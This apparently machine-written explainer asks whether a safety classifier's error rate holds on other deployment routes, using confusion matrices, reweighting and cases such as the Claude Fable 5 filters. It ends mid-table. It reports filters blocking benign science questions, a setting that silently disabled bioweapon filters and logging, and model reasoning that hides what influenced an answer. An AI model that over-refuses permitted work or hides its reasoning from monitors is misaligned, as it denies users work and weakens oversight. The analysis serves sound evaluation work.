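# Whether a classifier's measured error rate holds on other deployment routes and prompts

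## What a classifier error rate is and what it belongs to

A classifier is a system that sorts inputs into categories. Online services run classifiers on requests to chatbots, posts on social networks and text that AI models produce. Most of these uses need only two categories, and the classifier either flags an input as harmful or passes it. Some classifiers are models trained for this one task. Others are probes, which read the internal activations of a larger model (the numbers it computes while it processes a text). A third kind is a general-purpose language model prompted to do the task, for instance with an instruction to answer yes or no to whether a message asks for help with a crime.

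Developers summarise a classifier's mistakes as an error rate, which they usually measure on one set of inputs, with one prompt and through one piece of software. Other apps may then use the same classifier with different prompts and settings, and people often quote the original rate for all of them. Whether that is justified depends first on what the rate describes.

### The confusion matrix

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests in a day and 100 of them are harmful. The base rate, the share of requests that are harmful, is then 0.1%. A classifier checks every request, and comparing its verdicts with the correct answers gives four counts, which form a table called the confusion matrix.

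| | Harmful requests | Benign requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 90 (true flags) | 999 (false flags) | 1,089 |
| Pass | 10 (misses) | 98,901 (correct passes) | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that the classifier flags, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful inputs that it does not flag, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, here 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%. Medical writers tend to give the complements of the two error rates, which are sensitivity (1 − FNR, here 90%, called recall in machine learning) and specificity (1 − FPR, here 99%).

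It is easy to hear "a false positive rate of 1%" as "1% of the flags are wrong". In this table 92% of the flags are wrong. The FPR has the benign requests as its denominator and precision has the flags, and because benign requests outnumber harmful ones by almost a thousand to one, a small share of them is still a large pile. Writing b for the base rate, the relation is

precision = b(1 − FNR) / [b(1 − FNR) + (1 − b)FPR].

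So precision can change a lot while the FPR and FNR stay the same. It would rise to 48% if 1,000 of the 100,000 requests were harmful instead of 100, and drop below 1% if only 10 were.

The formula also shows that false positives affect precision more than missed requests do when harm is rare. Catching all ten missed requests would raise precision from 8% to 9%, while cutting the FPR to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that watches computer networks for attacks, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems. UT Austin's lecture *Intrusion Detection* describes a detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of valid connections, on a network where 1% of the traffic is hostile. About 92% of its alarms are false, nearly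 the same share as in the table above, because the base rate and the FPR are both ten times as high and the two changes cancel.

Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, helps very little here because the classifier in the table scores 99.0%, while one that passed everything would score 99.9%.

### Thresholds and reference labels

Many classifiers compute a score, often between 0 and 1, and use a threshold to decide whether to flag or pass the input. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter flags both as spam, while with a threshold of 0.95 it flags only the first. Raising the threshold makes the filter flag less spam and less legitimate email, so the FPR tends to fall and the FNR tends to rise.

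A developer can therefore reach almost any FPR by moving the threshold, but lowering the FPR this way means missing more harm. *Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) argues that setting a target for a medical test's sensitivity alone is usually pointless, because the tester can always shift the cut-off until the test meets the target. An FPR reported without the FNR at the same threshold has the same problem.

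The counts in the confusion matrix depend on knowing which 100 requests were harmful. In practice, evaluators rely on a reference label for each input, which is the verdict they treat as correct when they count errors. This label may come from human reviewers or a stronger AI system, and it can be wrong too.

### From request to action

A company might build two products on one classifier, a language model that reads a prompt and returns a score. One is a homework app for pupils. The other is an API, an interface through which other companies' software sends requests. Both might receive the question "Which cleaning products make a poisonous gas if you mix them?" A route is the whole path from such a request to the action taken, and its configuration is its exact settings on a given date. The two routes might look like this.

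| Point on the route | Homework app | API |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Pupils' questions, short, in English | Requests from hundreds of businesses, in many languages |
| Input form | The latest message alone | The whole conversation with attached documents, cut at a maximum length |
| Prompt | Asks whether the message is unsuitable for a child | Asks whether the conversation would help someone plan violence |
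| Model and serving system | The March version, on the vendor's servers | The September version, compressed to run on cheaper machines |
| Threshold and decision rule | Flag at 0.5 and block the message | Flag at 0.9 and send the session to a reviewer after its second flag |

The first route could easily block the question about cleaning products while the second answers it, and both would be working as their designers intended.

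Traffic comes first because it differs before any software has run. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a paper on monitoring safety classifiers, points out that the mix of inputs also shifts over time as people find new uses for a product and attackers adapt.

Input form covers everything that happens to a request between the user and the classifier. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for its free content classifier, shows how much this can vary. A developer can send text or images directly to the classifier, or request scores along with a response from one of OpenAI's language models. In the second case, the classifier checks the arguments and outputs of any software tools the model calls, when these appear in the conversation, but not the tools' names or descriptions. Seven of the classifier's thirteen categories, including hate, work on text only, and an image without accompanying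 text scores 0 in all seven. A hateful slogan therefore gets a hate score if an app forwards it as typed text, but a 0 if the app forwards only a screenshot of it.

Classifiers trained for a single task may have no prompt. When a language model is used as a classifier, the prompt defines harm and sets the form of the answer, so two products with different prompts are in effect using the model for different classification tasks.

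The model behind a product can change even when the product's own code stays the same. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and warns developers that policies built on the scores may need recalibration. A threshold of 0.8 that a team tuned in spring may flag a different set of messages by autumn. Two products can also differ in their serving systems, the software and hardware that run the model. For example, one may store the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory.

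App developers often set the threshold themselves. According to *Safety settings*, Google's guide to the filters that come with its Gemini models, developers can choose a blocking level for each category of harm and change it for each request. The strictest level blocks content with even a low probability of being unsafe. In Gemini 2.5 and later models, the adjustable filters are off by default, though protections against a few core harms, such as content that endangers children, always stay on. An adjustable filter that is off has an FPR of zero and an FNR of 100%, so two apps that both "use Gemini's safety filters" can have very different error rates.

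The decision rule determines how the classifier's verdict affects what a user sees. OpenAI advises developers to treat its moderation scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocks. When an app streams a response to the screen as the model writes it, the scores arrive only after the full text is written, so the user may already have read text that the classifier correctly flags.

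### The four things a rate depends on

In medical statistics, an estimand is the full description of the quantity a study sets out to estimate. In *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues (2025) divide the estimand for a diagnostic test into the population, the condition to detect, the test with its decision rule, the accuracy measure, and the handling of events that disturb the test. They argue that if any of these changes, the study answers a different clinical question. For the classifiers discussed here, the list reduces to a configuration, a population of inputs, a labelling rule and a unit of counting.

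The configuration includes what happens when the classifier returns no usable verdict. Fierenz and colleagues illustrate this with made-up figures for a lung scan that coughing can spoil. Of 40 patients with cancer, 28 get a positive result, a sensitivity of 70%. If the doctors count every patient who coughed as positive, sensitivity becomes 90%. If they count all of them as negative, it becomes 30%. Content moderation involves the same choice when requests time out or return an error, and an app that lets those requests through has a different FNR from one that holds them back. Referral to a human raises a similar problem because it adds a third outcome. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026), an audit of a system that screens for malicious instructions hidden in what an AI model reads, observes that a detector with three outcomes has no FPR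 until someone decides how to reduce the three to two, and that authors rarely state how they did it.

The FPR depends on the population of inputs, even though the base rate does not enter its formula, because some benign inputs are closer to the threshold than others. A request for a soup recipe is far from any threshold, and a toxicology student's question is close to one. *Effects of disease severity distribution on the performance of quantitative diagnostic methods* describes the same pattern in clinical tests: accuracy runs from almost 100% for the clearly healthy and the clearly ill down to about 50%, or chance level, for patients near the cut-off. A sample full of easy cases therefore yields a better figure for the same test. Korevaar and colleagues write that accuracy is "not a fixed property" of a test.

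A change in the labelling rule can change both error rates even when the classifier's verdicts stay the same. In the earlier confusion matrix, a second team of reviewers with a stricter policy might count 300 of the 999 false flags as harmful and agree with the first team about everything else. There would then be 400 harmful requests, of which the classifier caught 390. The FPR would fall from 1% to 0.7%, the FNR would fall from 10% to 2.5%, and precision would rise from 8% to 36%. Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, discuss the same problem in medicine, where a study's reported accuracy depends strongly on the accuracy of the reference standard and of the people who interpret results. With safety classifiers, there is often no fact, such as the presence of a tumour, that determines which label is correct. *Regime-Conditional Verification* notes that there is no agreed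 formal definition of safety for language models, and that the policy a classifier learned in training may differ from the policy of the company that deploys it. When the policies differ, some of what the company counts as classifier error is disagreement about the rules.

An error rate also depends on the unit being counted. The 1% in the confusion matrix is a share of messages. Suppose each session consists of 20 benign messages and the company wants to know what share of sessions get at least one false flag. The message-level rate can't settle this alone, because the answer depends on how the errors are spread across sessions. If the errors are independent, the answer is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. It could be as low as 1% if they are concentrated in a few sessions, and it is 20% if no session gets more than one. Published work uses different units too. *RuleAutoPilot* (2026), which describes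 a system for writing network-security rules, computes its FPR over whole recordings of benign traffic and counts a recording as one false positive whether it sets off one alert or five hundred.

### A number without its conditions

Medicine has a checklist, the STARD 2015 reporting guideline, meant to keep such conditions attached to a result. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* lists some of its 30 items, including the intended use of the test, the reference standard, the cut-off, the treatment of missing results and the confidence intervals. AI developers sometimes publish comparable detail. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) states that its scores come only from public test data and date from the model's release in September 2024. The scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, which summarize performance across all thresholds, so a developer cannot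 work out the FPR of any particular app from them.

A test's conditions often get lost when its result is restated a few times. Suppose an engineer at the company with the two products logs a test on the homework app (March version, threshold 0.5). The classifier flagged 120 of 12,000 English messages, or 1.0% (95% interval 0.8% to 1.2%). It received the messages one at a time, and two reviewers had judged all of them benign under the current policy. The quarterly safety report has room for one line, so its author writes, "The classifier has a false positive rate of 1%." That is a fair summary for a reader who knows which test it describes. A colleague preparing the product page for the API doesn't know, and writes, "Only one flag in a hundred is a mistake."

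The colleague still quotes 1%, but as the share of flags that are mistakes rather than the share of benign messages that are flagged. On traffic like that in the confusion matrix, 92% of flags would be mistakes. The colleague also applies the number to the API, which differs from the homework app in every respect listed in the table of routes. For the app, 1% is a measured rate, because the engineer ran labelled inputs through the same route that the log records for it. For the API, it could at best be an inferred rate, which is an error rate taken from another route on the basis of a stated argument. Nobody at the company has stated such an argument.

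## Conditions under which a rate measured on one route holds on another

An argument for quoting the homework app's 1% for the API would have to show that the two routes agree on everything that goes into the number. An FPR is an average over benign inputs. Let w(x) be the share of a route's benign traffic that consists of input x, and let f(x) be 1 if the route flags x and 0 if it passes it. Then

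FPR = Σ w(x) f(x),

where the sum runs over all benign inputs. The FNR has the same form, except that the sum runs over harmful inputs and counts passes.

A rate measured on one route holds on another if the two meet four conditions:

- They give the same verdict on the same input, so f is the same.
- They receive the same mix of inputs, so w is the same. A different mix will also do if someone knows what it is and can reweight the result.
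- Their evaluators use the same labelling rule, which decides which inputs belong in the sum.
- Their evaluators use the same unit of counting, which decides whether x stands for a message, a session or something else.

Two routes that fail all four could still have the same FPR by luck, but nobody would know without measuring both.

Some of these conditions are much cheaper to check than others.

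| Condition | Reading code and settings | Using inputs without labels | Using labelled inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | Can reveal a difference, rarely rules one out | Replaying inputs through both routes gives the disagreement rate | Shows whether the disagreements fall on harmful or benign inputs |
| Same mix | Little help | Logs show language, length and subject | Necessary for the mix among harmful inputs |
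| Same labelling rule | Little help, though written policies may differ openly | No help | Two teams label the same sample and compare |
| Same unit | Usually settles it | Not necessary | Necessary for converting one unit into another |

A single setting can break the same-verdict condition. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, where a flag meant only for internal use switched off both the filters' blocking and the logging. The filters blocked nothing on this route, so their false negative rate there was effectively 100%, whatever their error rates elsewhere. Someone had to read the settings or the raw transcripts to find the problem, because traffic with this flag set left no record in the classifier's logs.

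Showing from code that two routes agree is harder, because part of a route often runs on a vendor's servers. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a test of the filter attached to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, warns that this filter runs on the server and can change while the model stays the same.

An engineer can measure the disagreement rate between two routes by sending the same logged requests through both and counting how often the verdicts differ. A language model may give different verdicts on the same request, so it helps to send the requests through one route twice first. Nobody has to decide which verdict is right, so the engineer can easily replay 100,000 requests.

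### How far a disagreement rate limits the error rates

Suppose the engineer replays n benign inputs through routes A and B. Only A flags s of them, and only B flags t of them. Inputs that both routes flag add equally to both FPRs, so the difference comes entirely from the disagreements:

FPR of A − FPR of B = (s − t)/n.

The disagreement rate is (s + t)/n. Neither s nor t can be negative, so the gap between the two FPRs cannot be larger than the disagreement rate. The gap equals the disagreement rate if all the disagreements are in the same direction, and it is zero if s equals t.

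This limit is useful because it requires almost no labelling. The service in the earlier confusion matrix had 100,000 requests, of which 100 were harmful. Suppose a second route gives a different verdict on 200 of the 100,000, and nobody has labelled those 200. The FPR changes most if all 200 are benign and their verdicts all change in the same direction. It would then move by 200 out of 99,900, or about 0.2 percentage points. The first route's FPR was 1%, so the second route's must be between about 0.8% and 1.2%.

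The two routes agree on 99.8% of requests, but the same 200 disagreements allow the second route's FNR to be anything from 0% to 100%. The first route caught 90 of the 100 harmful requests. If the second misses all 100, its FNR is 100%, and this accounts for only 90 of the 200 disagreements. If it catches all 100, its FNR is 0%, and this accounts for only 10.

If the routes disagree on a share d of all requests and the base rate is b, their FPRs differ by at most d/(1 − b) and their FNRs by at most d/b. When harm is rare, the FPR bound is close to d, while the FNR bound is many times larger. At a base rate of 0.1%, the FNR is guaranteed to move by no more than 5 percentage points only if the routes disagree on at most 5 of the 100,000 requests.

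The disagreements are very unlikely to include every harmful request, but they probably include more than a proportional share. Two similar routes tend to disagree about inputs near the threshold, where harmful requests are more common than among inputs that score far below it. On the first route, 8% of flagged requests were harmful, against 0.1% of all requests. If 8% of the 200 contested requests were also harmful, that would be 16 harmful requests, and the FNR could move by 16 points.

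The engineer can tighten the limits a little without labels by counting which route raised each contested flag. If the first route alone flagged 150 of the 200 and the second alone flagged 50, the second route's FPR can be at most 0.05 points higher or 0.15 points lower. Its FNR could still be anything, since the 150 flags that the second route didn't raise could include all 90 harmful requests that the first route caught.

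Labelling just the 200 contested requests helps much more. A reviewer who does this learns exactly how many more or fewer harmful requests the second route misses, although not how many both routes miss together. (Paired tests and sample sizes belong to the design of a full measurement.)

Even for the FPR, high agreement needs two qualifications. An increase of 0.2 points is modest when the FPR is 1%, but it would triple an FPR of 0.1%. More importantly, the limit on the change applies only to the kind of inputs the engineer replayed. The homework app and the API may agree on 99.8% of pupils' questions and still disagree often about long business documents, which the app never receives.

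### Reweighting a different mix of inputs

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they want to apply a trial's result to people who did not take part in it. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call the problem transportability. They define it as a licence to transfer causal effects from an experiment to a new population in which researchers can only observe. In their example, a trial in Los Angeles estimates a treatment's effect at each age, and the researchers want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. The natural solution is to keep the effect at each age and average it over New York's ages:

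effect in New York = Σ (effect at age z in Los Angeles) × (share of New Yorkers aged z).

Demographers have used this kind of adjustment for about a century. According to Pearl and Bareinboim, its validity depends on the assumption that people of the same age respond to the treatment in the same way in both cities. They record such assumptions in a selection diagram, a drawing of causes and effects with an extra marker on every mechanism that might differ between the two populations. A researcher who leaves a marker out is assuming that the mechanism is the same in both.

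Pearl and Bareinboim write about causal effects, but by analogy, the type of request can take the place of age for a classifier, and the share of benign requests flagged can take the place of the effect. Suppose the homework app flags 4% of benign chemistry questions and 0.5% of other benign questions, and that one benign question in seven is about chemistry. Its overall FPR is then 1%. If half of the API's benign requests are about chemistry, and the rate for each type of request is the same as on the app, the API's FPR is 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 0.5%, or 2.25%. The app's overall rate doesn't hold for the API, but the API's rate can be calculated from the app's rates for each type and the API's mix of requests.

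Now suppose the API also uses a threshold of 0.9 instead of 0.5. The 4% and 0.5% rates were measured at the old threshold. Any weighted average of them lies between 0.5% and 4%, while the API might flag 0.1% of both types. Reweighting changes only w in the formula at the start of this section, so it can correct for a changed population but not for a change in the decision function f. If the threshold is the only change to f and the engineer kept the scores from the app's test, the engineer can measure the missing rates by applying the 0.9 threshold to those scores. A new prompt or model would require new scores.

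Reweighting can also go wrong when the decision function is the same, if the types are badly chosen. Pearl and Bareinboim show this by replacing age with language skill. Skill does not affect how people respond to the treatment, but it is correlated with age, which does. Suppose the Los Angeles trial recorded only skill, and skill is distributed differently in New York. If this is because New Yorkers are older, the researchers may need to reweight. If New Yorkers are the same age but learn the language earlier, the Los Angeles result already holds there, and reweighting would introduce an error. The researchers cannot tell from the recorded data which explanation is correct.

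Reweighting a classifier's error rate by message length could easily mislead. In the homework app, long messages might be wrongly flagged more often because pupils write at length about difficult subjects. API messages might be long because a client's software adds a signature to each one, which the classifier ignores. Reweighting the app's results to match the API's message lengths would then raise the estimated false positive rate for no reason. Reweighting by subject is safer, but a pupil and a fertiliser company ask different questions even about chemistry.

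The medical researchers in the example cannot rerun their trial in New York, but an engineer can usually send the app's inputs through the API and check whether the verdicts stay the same. Engineers can therefore test much of what Pearl and Bareinboim have to assume.

Without such a test, the case for applying the rate to the API is very weak. Pearl and Bareinboim note that when every variable in a diagram has a marker, nothing learned about one population can be applied to the other. The homework app and the API come close to this case because they differ at every point on the route. The colleague who copied the 1% onto the API's product page had assumed that none of these differences mattered. Pearl and Bareinboim think researchers often do this, and that they "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

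### Who decides what counts as an error

A new labelling rule can change both error rates while every verdict stays the same, as in the earlier example of the stricter review team. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) gives an idea of how much a rule can matter. It covers language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it acknowledges what influenced the answer.

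Young gave 12 models 498 questions, each with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, and kept the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the answer in the hint. Three classifiers then judged whether the reasoning in each case acknowledged the hint:

- A set of 38 search patterns, which look for phrases such as "the professor suggested", found 74.4% of the cases faithful.
- A pipeline that used the same patterns, and then let three language models vote on whatever the patterns had missed, found 82.6% faithful.
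- Claude Sonnet 4, prompted to judge whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, found 69.7% faithful.

In a typical disputed case, a model notes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and arrives at B. The search patterns count this as faithful because the text mentions the hint, but the Sonnet judge counts it as unfaithful because the model presents its own analysis as the reason for its answer. Young calls these criteria mention and dependence, and considers both defensible. The choice between them can also change how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 under the pipeline, with 98.9%, and seventh under the Sonnet judge, with 68.3%.

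Young reports no error rates because nobody labelled the cases by hand. But the published counts can be used to test one classifier against another, with the second classifier's verdicts as the reference labels. The table does this for the 2,034 cases with sycophancy hints, which steer the model towards agreeing with someone's stated opinion. It counts a verdict of "faithful" as a flag.

| Reference label | Classifier under test | FPR | FNR |
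|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet judge | Pipeline | 94% (883 of 937) | 0.2% (2 of 1,097) |
| Pipeline | Sonnet judge | 4% (2 of 56) | 45% (883 of 1,978) |

Both rows contain the same texts and verdicts. The pipeline appears to flag far too much when Sonnet is the reference, and Sonnet misses almost half of what it should flag when the pipeline is the reference.

These counts also show how close the gap between two classifiers' rates can come to its upper limit, the share of cases on which they disagree. On the sycophancy hints, the pipeline and the Sonnet judge disagreed about 885 cases, or 43.5%. All but two of the disagreements went in the same direction, so the gap between their faithfulness rates was about 43 points, nearly the maximum possible. On grader hints, another of the study's five hint types, they disagreed about 19% of cases. These disagreements split 313 to 230 and mostly cancelled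 out, leaving a gap of 2.9 points.

Young attributes the gaps to the difference in criteria and rules out measurement error. That is plausible for sycophancy, where the disagreements are so lopsided, but the study can't fully separate the two explanations because it has no human labels to show how often each classifier misapplied its own criterion. The pipeline's three models also read reasoning cut to 4,000 characters, which may account for some of the disagreement.

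Evaluators often use a language model's labels as the reference because human labelling is slow and expensive. Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* (2026) summarises a survey by Google researchers, which found that models trained to follow instructions tend to label too little content as abusive, while models trained on human feedback tend to label too much. A reference that labels too much as abusive will count some of a classifier's false flags as correct, so the measured false positive rate will be lower than the true one. The survey concludes that evaluators still need to check model labels against human ones.

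Meta does this for a system that decides which stored data need privacy protection. According to Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026), people settle the reference labels, and Meta keeps those labels separate from the models' recommendations. The labels need care because, for example, a data field called "age" may hold a person's age, which requires protection, or how long a temporary file may be kept, which doesn't.

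Anthropic gives similar advice in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), warning that a safety claim can be no sounder than the evaluation behind it. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company also recommends validating AI graders against human experts and documenting test configurations.

Readers can apply this standard to figures that Anthropic published four weeks earlier. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks Claude to assess the safety of a conversation after each of its responses. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. On Claude Fable 5, this self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, including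 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%.

The 78% and the 94% are measured against the stronger classifier's flags. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* keeps this qualification. Shortening the result to "catches 78% of harmful conversations" would change the claim. Suppose the stronger classifier flagged 1,000 conversations and people then found that 700 of them were harmful. Self-assessment also flagged 780 of the 1,000, and between 480 and 700 of those could be harmful, so it would have caught between 69% and 100% of the 700 harmful conversations. Any harmful conversations that neither system flagged would lower that rate.

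The meaning of the 1% is less clear. In their summary, Zhang and colleagues do not name a reference label for it or say whether people confirmed the stronger classifier's verdicts. If a false positive means any flagged conversation that the stronger classifier passed, harm that only self-assessment detected would count as an error. This could matter in practice, because Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods did not identify. If people had confirmed that the conversations were benign, the 1% would be an FPR in the usual sense. Comparing it with another filter's 1% requires knowing which definition was used.

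The figures also depend on Fable 5 and the conversations in the test. The model that holds the conversation also assesses it, so replacing the model replaces the classifier. Business Today reports that the system is available on every Claude model released since Fable 5, and Zhang and colleagues expect its assessments to improve as the models do, which would change these rates. The gap between 78% and 94% shows that the mix of conversations matters too. A product whose flagged conversations were mostly low-priority would have an overall figure below 78%, even with the same model and instruction.

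Finally, the figures count conversations, although Claude makes an assessment after every response. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* counts harmless multiple-choice questions that the model's filter blocks, so its FPR differs from the 1% in both unit and classifier. If a single assessment can flag a whole conversation, a product with longer conversations would probably have a higher FPR.

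## Differences in the traffic each route receives

Two routes can run identical software and still have different error rates, because different people use them. The earlier calculation for chemistry questions on the API took a weighted average of the FPRs for two types of request. With any number of types, a route's FPR is

FPR = Σ (type's share of benign traffic) × (FPR on that type),

where the sum runs over all types of benign input.

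### Two figures for the filters on Claude Fable 5

In its launch post for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the model's safeguards trigger, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. These safeguards are classifiers meant to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When they flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer it instead.

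A pseudonymous tester reported a very different rate in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. The tester put 120 academic questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions, to Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line client. The filters blocked 43 of them, or 36%, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
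| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes.

Both figures can be true. Anthropic counts sessions, which may contain many requests, while the tester counts single questions. Anthropic's figure includes real attempts at misuse, and the tester's covers only questions that the tester considers harmless. The populations also differ, since Anthropic averages over everyone who used the model. Suppose 4% of sessions touched on biology or chemistry, and the safeguards were triggered in all of those sessions and in 0.5% of the rest. The total would be about 4.5%, which fits Anthropic's figure, but a biology teacher would still find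 the model useless for work.

Anthropic's figure puts an upper limit on the average false positive rate across all users. If the classifiers trigger in under 5% of all sessions and a share b of sessions is harmful, they trigger in under 5%/(1 − b) of the benign ones, which is barely more than 5% when harmful sessions are rare. Any particular customer's rate could still be far above that limit.

The tester's 36% is also an average, weighted by how many questions the tester chose to ask in each subject. The test covered three subjects that should be safe, three close to biology and chemistry, and two that the filters presumably target. Adding ten more subjects like mathematics, with 15 questions each and no blocks, would have lowered the rate to 16%. Few products are likely to receive either mix of questions.

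Whether the 43 blocks were errors depends on the labelling rule. Anthropic says in the launch post that it had Fable 5 hand most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 so that it could release the model quickly. If the filter is meant to flag these subjects, it made no false positives, because it flagged none of the 60 questions on other subjects, but it missed 17 of the 60 questions on biology, chemistry, medicine and virology, an FNR of 28%. The tester instead counted a harmless question as benign whatever its subject, which is more useful to a customer. Anthropic seems to accept this rule, since it promises to reduce false positives.

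The results for each subject are more useful to a developer than the total. The filters blocked none of the 45 general questions (mathematics, philosophy and econometrics) and 32 of the 45 life-science questions (biology, chemistry and medicine), or 71%. The formula gives an FPR of about 1.4% (0.02 × 71%) for a homework service that receives 98% general and 2% life-science questions, and about 71% for a biology tutoring service that receives only life-science questions.

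The homework service's estimated FPR of 1.4% is uncertain, mainly because it relies on only 45 general questions. None were blocked, but the true rate on general questions could still be as high as 6.4% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval), which would raise the service's FPR to 7.7%. The life-science questions add much less uncertainty. A 95% interval for their rate runs from roughly 57% to 82%, but they make up only 2% of the traffic, so this range changes the total by only about a quarter of a percentage point either way.

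Both intervals assume a random sample, but the tester took the first 15 questions in each subject. If the file groups similar questions, 15 in a row provide less information than 15 drawn at random. The rates have probably also changed since the test, because a replacement classifier described in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* flags benign coding requests more often.

### What the blocks did to benchmark scores

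Companies that evaluate AI models encountered the same filters with other mixes of questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested Fable 5 before its release, counted how often Opus 4.8 answered instead and found that this happened mostly on science questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, gives a count for a coding benchmark. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, collects results from several other evaluators. The table lists their figures with the two above.

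| Inputs | Unit | Share that triggered the filters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday use, averaged over users | Session | Under 5% | Anthropic |
| Intelligence Index, a set of ten benchmarks | Task | About 8% | Artificial Analysis |
| Humanity's Last Exam, very hard questions from many fields | Task | 9% | Artificial Analysis |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, coding tasks in a command line | Trial | 20.9% | Anthropic |
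| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks for AI agents | Task | About 35% | *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* |
| The tester's academic questions | Question | 36% | *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* |

The effect on scores was largest for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but without these safeguards, scored 94.1% in Anthropic's tests. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a score of 93.18% for Fable 5 when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the score fell to 55.56% when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. Its score on Vals AI's overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, presumably because few of the index's tasks involve the blocked subjects.

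The two GPQA scores also imply that the filters blocked between about 38% and 44% of the questions. The 37.6-point gap consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly, which sets the lower bound. Fable 5 answered 55.56% of the set correctly without help, so it refused at most 44%.

The quality of the answers a user gets depends on the route. Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps automatically pass a flagged request to Opus 4.8 and tell the user. The API refuses the request unless the developer has set up a fallback. The same false positive therefore gives an app user a slightly weaker answer and an API customer without a fallback no answer. Claude Code's behaviour is less clear. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes an automatic switch recorded only in a log, but the tester's blocked questions in Claude Code ended in an error message. The client's version or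 the tester's use of a script may explain the difference.

Later Claude models have the same problem. Vals AI (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 in July and found that counting fallbacks as failures lowered the model's Terminal-Bench score from 84.64% to 81.27%, but lowered its score on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by only 0.01 points. In September, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported frequent refusals on tasks close to biology and cybersecurity. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* found that the safeguards still refused many biological queries, including benign ones.

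### Inputs from sources the classifier has never seen

Reweighting uses an error rate for each type of input, and developers often measure these rates on data from the same sources as the classifier's training data. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested how much this overstates a classifier's performance. Fomin trained probes to tell malicious prompts from benign ones, using 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the emails, documents or tool outputs that an AI agent reads.

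Researchers usually test such classifiers by cross-validation. They shuffle the data from all the datasets together, split it into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. Every test part then contains prompts from the same datasets as the training parts. Leave-one-dataset-out testing instead trains the classifier on all datasets but one and tests it on the one left out.

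Fomin compares the two methods by AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of malicious prompts caught against the FPR at each threshold. AUC equals the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing, a drop of 8.4 points. If each pair has one malicious and one benign prompt, the share of pairs in which the benign prompt scores higher rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across the four models that Fomin compared in full, the drop in AUC ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

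Part of the drop may be an artefact. The 0.912 comes from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained probes (Fomin merged two similar datasets), which may not score on the same scale. Results for single datasets avoid this problem, and some worsened much more. On the Enron dataset of benign office emails, for example, the probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of the test emails when its training data included other Enron emails and 17.4% when it included none, though the two figures come from different samples of the dataset.

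Here are the false positive rates at a threshold of 0.5 for all five benign datasets, each measured with a probe not trained on that dataset.

| Benign dataset | Prompts | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| dolly_15k | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| openorca | 9,997 | 2.0% |
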